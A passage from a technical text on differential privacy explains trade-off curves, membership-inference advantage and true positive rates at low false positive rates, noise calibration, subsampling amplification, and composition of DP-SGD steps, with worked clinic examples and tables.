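The integral is largest when φ is 1 wherever q exceeds p and 0 elsewhere. Its value is then Q(E) − P(E), where E is the set of outputs with q > p. No other event has a larger difference, so this value is the total variation distance. It is also the hockey-stick divergence at γ = 1. Since γ = e^ε, this corresponds to ε = 0, so η = δ(0). If the curve is symmetric, the maximum occurs where the two error rates are equal.

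For Gaussian noise, q exceeds p when y > μ/2. The false positive rate at that threshold is 1 − Φ(μ/2) and the true positive rate is Φ(μ/2), which gives

$$\eta=2\,\Phi(\mu/2)-1 .$$

In the clinic example with σ = 1, the attacker guesses that the target's record was used whenever the published count exceeds 120.5. The attacker makes this guess correctly in 691 of 1,000 runs with the record and wrongly in 309 of 1,000 runs without it, an advantage of 38 percentage points.

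Any program that computes a privacy profile can compute η, which is the value of δ at ε = 0. A single (ε, δ) pair, the conventional budget, gives a much looser bound on advantage. The best bound from such a pair is (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is 98 percent for the clinic's ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Yeom and colleagues had a weaker bound for pure differential privacy, e^ε − 1, which is uninformative once ε passes 0.69 because it exceeds 1.

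### Why advantage alone misleads

Yeom and colleagues defined advantage as an average over randomly drawn datasets and people, so a model that completely exposes one patient in a thousand can still have an advantage close to zero. The formula with f avoids this by taking the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. But advantage still gives false accusations and missed members equal weight, so it depends on the curve at only one point, usually one with a high false positive rate. The clinic's best attacker by this measure accuses 31 percent of the people who are not in the data.

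Suppose the curator who publishes rows at random without noise now publishes each row with probability 1 percent. The attacker's advantage is then 1 percent, the same as under Gaussian noise with σ = 40. But the attacker can identify 1 percent of members from the published rows with no false accusations, whereas under the Gaussian noise an attacker who allows one false accusation per 100,000 non-members identifies about 1.1 members per 100,000.

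De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, says that a mechanism with f(0) < 1, such as the curator's, "fails catastrophically". His less obvious example is a method for releasing a private quantile that picks its output at random from the values in the dataset. If the output equals the target's value and nobody else shares that value, the attacker knows for certain that the target is in the dataset.

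Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge attacks by their true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent or less. As their main example, they trained an image classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 dataset and tested an attack that calls an image a training example if the model's error on it is low. The attack was right 60 percent of the time, but among the 1 percent of images with the lowest error, only 48 percent were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it found essentially no members. It was reliable only in identifying images with very high error as non-members.

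Carlini and colleagues then built a stronger attack, LiRA, which trains many models with and without the target and runs a likelihood-ratio test on the target model's confidence. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 64 percent, a small improvement, but it found 8.4 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) shows that a single attack can also have a greater advantage at a threshold where a smaller share of its accusations are correct. At its strictest threshold, the attack had an advantage of about 1 percent, and 93 percent of its accusations were correct. At the threshold with the greatest advantage, 22 percent, only 59 percent of its accusations were correct.

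The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it has the same weakness, because more than half of that area comes from false positive rates above 50 percent. Recent attack papers such as *LeakBoost* (2026) first report the true positive rate at low false positive rates, sometimes with the area under only that part of the curve.

### A ceiling on every attack and a score for one

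Carlini and colleagues' percentages measure how well particular attacks worked against particular models. The quantity 1 − f(α) is an upper bound on the success of any attack, including attacks nobody has invented, even when the attacker knows every other record. The two can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

An attack's results can only give an upper bound on the trade-off curve. LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4 percent rules out any claim that this training procedure has a trade-off curve above 0.916 at α = 0.001. The error-based attack's rate of zero rules out no such claim, and it would have been a mistake to take it as evidence of safety. Audits of private training use attacks to find these upper bounds.

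Measuring an attack's success also gets harder at low false positive rates, where it matters most. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-member images, so a false positive rate of 0.001 percent corresponds to a quarter of one image. Carlini and colleagues repeated each attack ten times, which still allows only two or three false positives in total. One can, however, evaluate a computed curve as easily at a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵ as at one half.

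### Ratios, precision and priors

At very low false positive rates, the difference between the two rates is tiny whatever the mechanism, so Kulynych and Honkela divide them instead. Under pure differential privacy the ratio of true to false positives is at most e^ε. Under μ-GDP the largest ratio is

$$\frac{1-f(\alpha)}{\alpha}=\frac{\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\mu\big)}{\alpha},$$

which grows without limit as α shrinks.

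They also tabulate precision, the share of accusations that are correct, at a fixed recall, or true positive rate (TPR). Precision here is TPR/(TPR + FPR), where FPR is the false positive rate. In the table below, the advantages come from *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), and the other figures come from Kulynych and Honkela.

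| μ | Largest advantage | Ratio at FPR 10⁻² | Ratio at FPR 10⁻³ | Ratio at FPR 10⁻⁵ | Precision at recall 10⁻² | Precision at recall 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 0.567 | 0.611 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 1.89 | 2.25 | 2.97 | 0.667 | 0.759 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.39 | 4.80 | 8.33 | 0.809 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 38% | 9.24 | 18.30 | 54.75 | 0.958 | 0.993 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 20.43 | 55.89 | 284.71 | 0.994 | >0.999 |
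| 2 | 68% | 37.21 | 137.81 | 1,175.97 | 0.999 | >0.999 |

At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, μ = 0.25 allows a ratio of about 3 and μ = 1 allows about 55. Advantage rises less than fourfold between those two rows, while the ratio rises eighteenfold. At a ratio of 55, the attacker still finds only 55 of every 100,000 members, though its claims of membership are almost always right. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much being identified harms those 55 members.

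Precision as defined here assumes that the record was as likely to be in the data as not. Suppose instead that the attacker starts from a prior probability π that it was. By Bayes' theorem, an accusation is then correct with probability

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-f(\alpha))}{\pi\,(1-f(\alpha))+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

The clinic's attacker has a true positive rate of 26 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent. With π = 1/2, 84 percent of the attacker's accusations are correct. With π = 1/100, only 5 percent are correct, because the many non-members produce far more false alarms than the few members produce hits. Lowering the false positive rate to 10⁻⁵ raises the share of correct accusations for π = 1/100 to 36 percent. An attacker searching a large population for a few members therefore needs a very low false positive rate, which is at the far left of the curve.

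As π shrinks, the posterior probability divided by π again approaches the ratio (1 − f(α))/α. De Fondeville calls the largest value of this ratio the maximum relative disclosure risk, which is the greatest factor by which an output can raise an attacker's probability. The risk is e^ε for Laplace noise but infinite for Gaussian noise, so he suggests computing it only for α above a minimum such as 10⁻² or 10⁻³.

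An attacker with a prior might also care about total error, counting mistakes of both kinds by how often they occur. The smallest achievable error is

$$R(\pi)=\min_{\alpha}\,\big[(1-\pi)\,\alpha+\pi f(\alpha)\big].$$

Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, introduced this function into the comparison of private mechanisms and proved that one can recover the whole curve from it. Their formula puts the weight π on α, but the two versions agree when f is symmetric. An attacker who doesn't see the output has an error of π or 1 − π, whichever is smaller.

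For π ≤ 1/2, taking π outside the minimum leaves the smallest value of f(α) + e^ε α with e^ε = (1 − π)/π, which is 1 − δ(ε). So

$$R(\pi)=\pi\,\big(1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \varepsilon=\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

δ(ε) is the fraction by which the output reduces the error of an attacker who thinks the odds against membership are e^ε to 1. For μ = 1 and π = 0.1, δ is 0.013, and the attacker's error falls from 10 to 9.87 percent. For π = 1/2, the error falls from 50 to 31 percent. An attacker who initially doubts membership gains little on average from the clinic's count, although a rare extreme value would change their mind.

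### How low is "low"?

Kaissis and colleagues object to quoting a single true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The theory gives no basis for deciding which false positive rate counts as low, and choosing one discards the rest of the curve. Without an agreed standard, a researcher could pick the rate that makes a new attack look best, much as one can hunt for a significant p-value.

Carlini and colleagues used false positive rates of 0.1 and 0.001 percent, while later work on setting noise used 1, 5 and 10 percent. The choice of rate can also reverse the ranking of two mechanisms, as it does for the Laplace and Gaussian noise compared earlier, because their curves cross.

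Carlini and colleagues asked for full curves on logarithmic axes and treated the single rate as an optional summary, which answers most of the objection when the curve is available. If a policy has to fix one number, a cap on the true positive rate at α also holds at every lower false positive rate, since the best attack's true positive rate cannot rise as α falls. But it doesn't cap the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. If the best attack on a mechanism identifies 9 percent of members at α = 0.01, it might identify the same 9 percent at α = 0, as it would for the row-publishing curator with q just under 0.09. Kaissis and colleagues propose the Δ-divergence, which compares two mechanisms over all priors at once.

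### Translating ε into μ

Organisations already have guidelines written for pure ε, and few for μ. Kulynych and Honkela convert between them by fixing a measure of attack success, computing its worst value under ε-differential privacy, and finding the μ that gives the same value. For the ratio at false positive rate α this has a closed form when α is below 1/(1 + e^ε):

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(e^{\varepsilon}\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha).$$

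At ε = 1 the formula gives μ = 0.40 for α = 10⁻², 0.31 for 10⁻³, 0.26 for 10⁻⁴ and 0.23 for 10⁻⁵. These values fall because the pure guarantee caps the ratio at e^ε for every α, while the Gaussian ratio keeps rising as α shrinks. No single μ > 0 matches the cap at every α, so one has to choose how small an α to consider.

Matching precision at a recall of 10⁻⁵ gives 0.22. Matching the privacy profile at ε = 2 gives 0.50 for δ = 10⁻⁵ and 0.38 for δ = 10⁻⁸. Most of these numbers lie between a fifth and two fifths of ε, which is why Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a conservative general rule and ε/3 where low-probability events don't matter. The general rule is based on tables rather than a theorem, and at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸ it gives μ = 0.4, which is slightly too generous. It converts a guideline of ε = 1 to μ = 0.2, or Gaussian noise with σ = 5.

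The more common (ε, δ) budgets need a different conversion. Gomez and colleagues give rough equivalents at δ = 10⁻⁵: μ = 0.5 for ε = 2, μ = 1 for ε = 4 and μ = 2 for ε = 10. Each pair describes the same Gaussian noise, whereas the ε/5 rule matches a Gaussian mechanism to a pure guarantee with similar attack risk. For these values of ε, the rule gives μ = 0.4, 0.8 and 2, which happen to be within a fifth of the equivalents above.

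### Setting the noise from a target risk

The usual way to choose noise is to fix δ below one over the number of people, pick an ε by convention, often between 2 and 10, and compute the σ that achieves the pair. If somebody later asks what this means for an attacker, the curator converts the pair into error rates. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, drop the intermediate budget. They choose a false positive rate α* and a false negative rate β* and look for the smallest σ that satisfies

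$$f_\sigma(\alpha^*)\ge\beta^* .$$

Suppose the clinic wants no attacker with a 1 percent false positive rate to catch more than 10 percent of members. If it uses an (ε, δ) budget with δ = 10⁻⁵, solving 0.01e^ε + 10⁻⁵ = 0.1 gives ε = 2.3, and Gaussian noise needs σ = 1.76 to meet that budget. Reading the Gaussian curve directly gives μ = Φ⁻¹(0.1) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) = 1.045, so σ = 0.96 is enough. The budget requires nearly twice the noise because its line touches the true curve at a false positive rate far below 1 percent.

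Private training has no such formula, so Kulynych and colleagues compute f from the distribution of the privacy loss log(q/p). They find the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability α when the record is absent. Then β is the probability that the loss is at or below that threshold when the record is present, corrected for ties at the threshold, where the attacker decides at random. One evaluation takes about half a second, and a search over σ for a run of 10,000 steps takes about a minute.

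With a sampling rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, calibrating to a cap on the true positive rate at 1, 5 or 10 percent false positives cut the noise by up to a factor of two, and calibrating to advantage cut it by up to a factor of 3.5. When the language model GPT-2 was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, accuracy in one comparison was 18.3 percentage points higher for the same guaranteed cap.

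These savings come entirely from replacing a loose estimate of the risk with a tight one. Training at a given σ is exactly as private as before, and a curator whose regulator requires a particular (ε, δ) pair saves nothing.

Calibrating to advantage allows a larger reduction in noise, but it can weaken protection at low false positive rates. A mechanism can meet a cap on η even if all of its leakage occurs at a false positive rate of zero, which the usual tiny δ forbids. Kulynych and colleagues prove that for a target of η = 0.5 there is a mechanism for which the attacker's true positive rate at α = 0.1 is about 30 percentage points higher than under calibration to a budget. For Gaussian noise the increase can be much smaller. They recommend constraining f(α*) instead, and keeping the standard budget for any mechanism that can fail catastrophically. They leave open which α* and β* would satisfy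 data-protection law.

### Reconstruction and attribute inference

Membership may be harmless to reveal. A hospital's patients might worry more that someone will infer a diagnosis or rebuild a whole record. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, show that the same curve bounds these attacks too. Their attacker knows every record but the target's and has a prior distribution over what the target's might be. Let b be the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the output. With the output, the chance of success is at most

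$$1-f(b).$$

The proof treats the attack as a membership test. For a possible target record z, an output counts as a hit if the attack, given that output, succeeds against z. By f-differential privacy, the probability of a hit when z is in the data is at most 1 − f applied to the probability of a hit when z is absent. Because 1 − f is concave, the same inequality holds after both probabilities are averaged over z. When z is absent, the output contains no information about it, so the average probability of a hit is at most b. Since 1 − f is increasing, the attack's probability of success is at most 1 − f(b).

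The column for a given false positive rate can therefore also be read as the column for a given baseline. With μ = 1, an attacker with a 1 percent baseline chance of guessing a diagnosis can succeed at most 9.2 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent baseline at most 84 percent. The gain over the baseline is never more than the advantage η, which is the worst case over all baselines.

For the 2020 US census, the bound on an attacker's success depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For the state-level release, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard analysis puts the worst-case gain of an attribute-inference attacker above 99 percentage points. An analysis through Rényi divergences gives 73 points, and the trade-off curve gives 52. Under a Gaussian curve with an advantage of 52 points, an attacker with a baseline of 1 in 10,000 would succeed at most about 1 percent of the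 time, which is a hundredfold increase but a gain of only about 1 percentage point. In model training, the trade-off curve allowed about 20 percent less noise than the Rényi analysis at the same risk.

The bound is loose in some settings, and Kulynych and colleagues give a stronger one for attributes with only two values. Their more practical worry is that a release can look safer than it is if the curator reports the gain for an unrealistically low baseline b. For example, someone inferring HIV status from national prevalence has a much lower b than someone who also knows the target's demographics.

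The guarantee also covers only the unit that defines neighbouring datasets. For language models trained on web text, that unit is often a document, and one person's details may appear in many documents. If each document has μ = 0.25, the guarantee for someone who appears in eight of them weakens to μ = 2, and an attacker's advantage against that person could be as high as 68 percent.

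## Computing the curve of one step: sampling, noise, and both

A short calculation gives the trade-off curve of one DP-SGD step from the curve for the noise alone. The same calculation also covers sampling without noise.

### One formula for three curves

Suppose the clinic includes each patient in a sample with probability q, counts the people with diabetes in the sample, and publishes that count with Gaussian noise. Let P be the distribution of the published figure when the target is not a patient, and Q its distribution when the sample includes the target. (Since q is the sampling rate here, P(y) and Q(y) will stand for the densities.) If the target is a patient, the sample still leaves them out with probability 1 − q, and the figure then follows P. So the attacker has to tell P from the mixture

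$$Q_q=(1-q)\,P+q\,Q .$$

Take any attack with false positive rate α, and let β be its miss rate when the sample is certain to include the target. In a fraction q of runs it misses with probability β. In the remaining runs the output comes from P, and the attack says "not used" with probability 1 − α. The smallest possible β is f(α), where f is the trade-off curve of the noise, so the curve with sampling is

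$$f_q(\alpha)=q\,f(\alpha)+(1-q)(1-\alpha).$$

This is exact. The best test at each false positive rate stays the same because the new likelihood ratio, 1 − q + q·Q(y)/P(y), increases with the old one.

Setting q = 1 gives noise alone, with the curve G_{1/σ}. Publishing the sample without noise makes f zero everywhere, which leaves (1 − q)(1 − α), the curve of the curator who publishes random rows. A step that does both has the curve

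$$q\,G_{1/\sigma}(\alpha)+(1-q)(1-\alpha).$$

The formula omits the other patients, although the sample includes a random selection of them too. Suppose the attacker learns which of them were sampled. If the draws are independent, the attacker learns nothing about the target from this and can subtract the others' contributions, leaving the noise plus the target's contribution if the sample includes it. An attacker without this knowledge can do no better, so the formula holds as a guarantee for every dataset.

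Some datasets attain it. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that the worst pair for one step is a dataset in which every record contributes zero and the same dataset with one more record that contributes the maximum. At the clinic, this means that only the target has diabetes. If 120 other patients have it and q = 0.1, the sample includes about 12 of them, give or take three, which would add to a real attacker's uncertainty.

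The formula assumes that records are drawn independently. In a batch of fixed size, adding one record removes another, so the sum can change by twice the clipping bound, and Lebeda and colleagues show that the noise must then be twice as large. The formula also assumes that outsiders see neither the batch nor its size. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) point out in *Counting on Dummies* that a server adding up messages from many devices can learn the batch size by counting them.

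### A sampling rate of one in ten

With q = 0.1, sampling alone gives the attacker an advantage of 0.1. Gaussian noise alone gives the same advantage at μ = 0.251, or σ of about 4. Combining sampling at q = 0.1 with noise at σ = 1 gives an advantage of 0.038, which noise alone reaches at μ = 0.096, or σ = 10.4. The table gives the best attacker's true positive rate against each of these mechanisms.

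| False positive rate | Sampling alone, q = 0.1 | Noise alone, σ = 1 | Both, q = 0.1 and σ = 1 | Noise alone, σ = 4.0 | Noise alone, σ = 10.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.100 | 0.00055 | 0.000064 | 0.000030 | 0.000015 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.101 | 0.0183 | 0.0027 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.260 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.841 | 0.534 | 0.599 | 0.538 |
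| Largest advantage | 0.100 | 0.383 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.038 |

As before, sampling alone is far less private than noise of equal advantage at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, sampling exposes one member in ten, while the noise exposes three in 100,000. Adding noise at σ = 1 to the sampling reduces its exposure to 6.4 in 100,000. That is still about four times the figure for noise alone with the same advantage as the combined step (0.038). The combined step is less private than that noise until the false positive rate reaches about 40 percent, and slightly more private above that.

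The division of labour between sampling and noise is easier to see in terms of the true positive rate:

$$1-f_q(\alpha)=\alpha+q\,\big(1-f(\alpha)-\alpha\big).$$

The bracket is the attacker's gain over blind guessing when the record is certain to be in the sample. Sampling multiplies this gain by q at every false positive rate, because the mechanism uses the record only with probability q. Since no gain exceeds 1, the total is at most q even if the noise gives no protection. The noise controls the bracket, which measures how much the output reveals when the record is sampled.

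Halving q to 0.05 makes the combined step more private by lowering the advantage to 0.019, and doubling σ to 2 lowers it to a similar 0.020. The results differ more at a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, where the attacker catches 3.7 members per 100,000 after the first change and 1.7 after the second. Blind guessing catches 1, so the extra noise removes far more of the attacker's gain over guessing. This is because sampling less often doesn't weaken the evidence in the runs that include the record.

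The f-divergences shrink at different rates too. At every output, Q_q(y) − P(y) is q times Q(y) − P(y). Total variation averages the size of this difference, so it falls by a factor of q, while the chi-squared divergence squares the difference, so it falls by q². In the example, total variation drops from 0.383 to 0.038 and chi-squared from 1.718 to 0.017. Plain noise would need μ = 0.096 to match the total variation and μ = 0.13 to match the chi-squared divergence, so no single μ describes a sampled step. Over long training runs, the chi-squared figure matters most.

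Sampling two mechanisms at the same rate preserves the order of their trade-off curves at every false positive rate α, so curves that cross still cross at the same α. Sampling a tenth of the data therefore can't settle the earlier comparison between Laplace and Gaussian noise.

### Evidence of presence and evidence of absence

Noise alone gives the same curve when the two datasets are swapped, but sampling breaks this symmetry.

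A very high count is good evidence that the sample included the target, but a very low count is only weak evidence that the target is not a patient, because the sample may have missed them. The ratio Q_q(y)/P(y) has no upper limit, but it never falls below 1 − q, so no output can be more than 1/(1 − q) times as likely without the record as with it. At q = 0.1, that limit is 1.11. An attacker who wrongly declares only one in 100,000 patients absent can therefore correctly identify at most 1.11 in 100,000 non-patients, compared with 6.4 in the other direction.

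In terms of budgets, the swapped direction satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = log(1/(1 − q)) = 0.105, even though the noise is Gaussian. The original direction needs some δ at every ε. One can get either profile from the other through the identity that Feldman and colleagues use,

$$H_\gamma(P\|Q)=\gamma\,H_{1/\gamma}(Q\|P)+1-\gamma ,$$

as long as the known profile extends to values of γ below 1.

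To give one curve that is valid in both directions, Dong and colleagues take the highest convex curve that fits under both f_q and its mirror image f_q⁻¹, as in the example of the row-publishing curator. They write this as

$$C_q(f)=\min\{f_q,\,f_q^{-1}\}^{**},$$

where the double star means taking the convex conjugate twice, an operation that returns exactly that convex curve. They prove that if a mechanism is f-DP, running it on a random fraction q of the data is C_q(f)-DP.

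For a symmetric f, let x* be the point where f(x*) = x*. Then

$$C_q(f)(\alpha)=\begin{cases} f_q(\alpha), & \alpha\le x^*,\\ x^*+f_q(x^*)-\alpha, & x^*\le\alpha\le f_q(x^*),\\ f_q^{-1}(\alpha), & \alpha\ge f_q(x^*).\end{cases}$$

With σ = 1 and q = 0.1, x* is 0.309 and f_q(x*) is 0.653. Below a false positive rate of 31 percent, C_q(f) equals f_q, so the small-α rows of the table remain valid. Between 31 and 65 percent, C_q(f) is the straight line 0.962 − α. At α = 0.5, the maximum true positive rate is 0.538 on this line and 0.534 on the exact curve in the original direction.

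That loss is tiny for one release but would grow if we applied C_q at each of thousands of steps. A tight analysis therefore keeps the two directions separate and combines them only at the end, as Lebeda and colleagues do.

### The older rule for budgets

Before trade-off curves, people computed the benefit of sampling on the budget directly. If a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, its sampled version satisfies (ε′, δ′) with

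$$\varepsilon'=\log\big(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big),\qquad \delta'=q\,\delta .$$

Balle and colleagues trace the first tight proof of "privacy amplification by subsampling" with independent draws to a 2012 paper by Li, Qardaji and Su.

For small ε, ε′ is roughly qε, so sampling one record in ten makes ε about ten times smaller, reducing 0.1 to 0.0105. For large ε, ε′ is closer to ε − log(1/q), so the same sampling subtracts only about 2.3, reducing 10 to 7.7.

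Gaussian noise with σ = 1 satisfies the budget ε = 4.4, δ = 10⁻⁵. With q = 0.1, the rule gives a new budget of ε′ = 2.2, δ′ = 10⁻⁶. This guarantee is correct, but it allows an attacker an advantage of 80 percent. The actual limit is 3.8 percent, and no attack can gain more than 10 percent on a record that enters one run in ten.

The rule maps each exact point on the original mechanism's profile to an exact point on the sampled mechanism's profile. Information is lost when someone keeps one pair and discards the rest of the profile. The pair ε = 0, δ = 0.383 becomes ε′ = 0, δ′ = 0.038, which is the correct advantage. The pair ε = 1, δ = 0.127 becomes ε′ = 0.159, δ′ = 0.0127. To get δ′ = 10⁻⁵ after sampling, the curator should start from the pair ε = 3.8, δ = 10⁻⁴, which gives ε′ = 1.7.

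Dong and colleagues prove their theorem by converting f into its full collection of (ε, δ) pairs, applying the old rule to each pair, and showing that the upper envelope of the resulting lines is C_q(f).

Their theorem improves the guarantee even when only a single (ε, δ) pair is known. In their example, a mechanism satisfies ε = 3, δ = 0.1, and q is 0.2. The old rule gives ε′ = 1.57, δ′ = 0.02, which allows an advantage of 66 percent, while the curve C_q(f_{ε,δ}) allows 18 percent. An (ε′, δ′) guarantee is symmetric, so it allows outputs to be as strong evidence of absence as of presence, which sampling rules out. On a graph, the new curve cuts off a triangle at the corner where the two lines of the old guarantee meet, leaving a shape that no single (ε, δ) pair can describe.

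### The proof through divergences

The hockey-stick divergence gives the rule in two lines. Set γ′ = 1 + q(γ − 1). At every output,

$$Q_q(y)-\gamma' P(y)=(1-q)P(y)+q\,Q(y)-\big(1+q(\gamma-1)\big)P(y)=q\,\big(Q(y)-\gamma P(y)\big).$$

Keeping the positive part and integrating over all outputs gives

$$H_{\gamma'}(Q_q\|P)=q\,H_\gamma(Q\|P),$$

and γ = e^ε turns this into the formulas for ε′ and δ′. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a conversion of this kind, with a separate formula for each direction, so that standard privacy software can take any mechanism's profile and return the profile of its sampled version.

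This calculation depends on a simple structure, in which one dataset's output is a mixture and the other's is one of its components. Under other sampling schemes both outputs are mixtures. If the neighbours differ by a replaced record, for instance, each dataset has its own version of the record that may or may not enter the batch. Balle and colleagues handle all of these cases with an identity they call advanced joint convexity. Write the two output distributions as

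$$A=(1-w)R+wA_1,\qquad B=(1-w)R+wB_1,$$

where R covers the runs that look the same on both datasets, and A₁ and B₁ cover the rest. Let γ′ = 1 + w(γ − 1) and b = γ′/γ. Then

$$H_{\gamma'}(A\|B)=w\,H_\gamma\big(A_1\,\big\|\,(1-b)R+bB_1\big).$$

The proof is again pointwise. Subtracting γ′B from A leaves w times

$$A_1-(1-w)(\gamma-1)R-\gamma' B_1 .$$

Since γ(1 − b) = γ − γ′ = (1 − w)(γ − 1) and γb = γ′, this equals A₁ − γ[(1 − b)R + bB₁]. Taking positive parts and integrating completes the proof.

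The first step in using the identity is to find w, the total variation distance between the two distributions over batches, which is q for independent draws and m/n for batches of m records out of n. The next step is to pair each batch that contains the record with a batch that differs from it in one place, and to bound the divergence for each pair using the original mechanism's profile δ(ε). By ordinary joint convexity, the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the average over the pairs, because an attacker who learns which pair occurred does at least as well as one who doesn't. This gives δ′ ≤ wδ(ε).

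The order of these steps matters. Balle and colleagues note that applying ordinary joint convexity directly, without first using the identity, reduces δ but not ε.

The asymmetry also follows from the identity. When only the first dataset contains the record, B₁ = R and the right-hand side is w·H_γ(A₁‖R). When only the second contains it, A₁ = R and the bound gains an extra factor b, which is below 1 when γ > 1 and w < 1.

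The pairing step depends on how "neighbour" is defined. Fixed-size batches suit neighbours that differ by a replaced record, because the replacement doesn't change the batch size, while independent draws suit neighbours that differ by an added or removed record. Balle and colleagues found a bound for independent draws with a replaced record, but they call it "quite cumbersome" because it sums over all possible batch sizes.

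### When a general bound is too pessimistic

Balle and colleagues derive their bounds from the original mechanism's privacy profile alone. They show that no better bounds of this kind exist by constructing a mechanism that attains them. It checks whether the target is in the batch and reports the answer through randomised response. Any bound that holds for every mechanism with a given profile must also hold for this one.

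Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) show in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* that a bound for a particular mechanism can still be tighter than the general one. The two bounds are identical for Gaussian noise with independent draws and one added or removed record, and Schuchardt and colleagues say this is why earlier work missed the difference. The bounds differ when a batch can expose the target to several different degrees.

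Sampling with replacement does this, because the same record can enter a batch more than once. Schuchardt and colleagues take 100 records, draw 8 with replacement, and add Gaussian noise at σ = 1. For ε of 2 or more, the general bound on δ is over ten times larger than their bound, which is still not tight.

The general bound is loose here because its proof uses a single evidence threshold γ for every case in which a record enters the batch at least once. A given record enters once with probability 7.5 percent and twice with probability 0.26 percent, so w, the probability of entering at least once, is about 7.7 percent. A double draw is about 30 times rarer than that, so an output that only a double draw could explain needs about 30 times as much evidence before it counts against privacy. The general bound counts every output from a double draw that passes γ, including many that fall short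 of this higher threshold.

Drawing with replacement can also weaken privacy. The bootstrap, a standard method, estimates a statistic's uncertainty by recomputing it on n draws with replacement from n records. Wang, Cheng and Awan (2022), in *Differentially Private Bootstrap*, gave counterexamples to a published claim that a noisy release computed on such a sample has the same privacy guarantee as one computed on the original data.

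Suppose nobody else in the clinic has diabetes, and compare a dataset in which the target has it with one in which they don't. In a large bootstrap sample, the target is missing 37 percent of the time, appears once 37 percent of the time, twice 18 percent, and three or more times 8 percent. With noise at σ = 1 and a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the attacker's true positive rate is 1.8 percent, about 30 times the 0.055 percent without resampling. But the largest advantage for this pair of datasets falls from 38 to 32 percent, because the target is often missing. Someone who checked only the advantage would conclude that the bootstrap had improved privacy.

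Wang and colleagues compute a curve for this case by treating each number of times the record can appear as a separate mechanism. If the output revealed which mechanism had run, the best attacker would divide a fixed false positive rate among them so that a small increase in any one's share would add the same number of true positives. The combined curve therefore joins points of equal slope on the separate curves, instead of averaging the curves at equal α. Applying C_q to this curve, where q is the probability that the record appears at all, gives the final guarantee. The guarantee is close to tight in their Gaussian example, but they leave open whether it can be improved in general. Over many bootstrap releases, the increase in μ settles at about 12 percent.

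The same issue arises without any replacement when one person contributes several records. Suppose someone contributes two records to a dataset, and a step samples from it at q = 0.1 with σ = 1. The batch contains neither record 81 percent of the time, one 18 percent, and both 1 percent. By the joint analysis of Schuchardt and colleagues, the worst case compares N(0, 1) with a mixture of N(0, 1), N(1, 1) and N(2, 1) in those proportions. At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the attacker detects 22 of every 100,000 such people, compared with 6.4 of every 100,000 people who contribute one record.

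The generic method applies the single-record curve twice, adding one record at a time. This gives a limit of 29 per 100,000 because it doesn't account for how rarely the two records land in the same batch. Even so, the 1 percent of runs that contain both records produce 12 of the 22 hits per 100,000, and the 18 percent that contain exactly one produce the other 10.

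## Combining the steps of a whole training run

One step of DP-SGD with q = 0.01 and σ = 1 gives an attacker an advantage of less than half a percentage point. But real training runs typically take between 1,000 and 300,000 steps (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021, *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*), and the worst-case attacker sees the output of every step. To find the trade-off curve for the whole run, we combine the curves of its steps.

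### Multiplying the distributions

Suppose one mechanism has the curve f = T(P, Q) and a second has g = T(P′, Q′). An attacker who sees both outputs has to tell a draw from P and a draw from P′ apart from a draw from Q and a draw from Q′. Dong and colleagues define the composition of the two curves accordingly:

$$f\otimes g = T(P\times P',\,Q\times Q'),$$

where × means that the two draws are independent. Many pairs of distributions share the curve f, but it doesn't matter which one we use. By Blackwell's theorem, some processing turns any such pair into any other, and the attacker can apply it to the first output while leaving the second alone.

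Each gradient in a training run depends on the weights that earlier steps produced, so the steps are not independent. Dong and colleagues prove that the composition rule still holds if step t is f_t-DP for every possible outcome of the earlier steps. Clipping ensures this in DP-SGD because it limits each example's contribution to C, whatever the weights are. The whole run is then (f₁ ⊗ f₂ ⊗ … ⊗ f_T)-DP.

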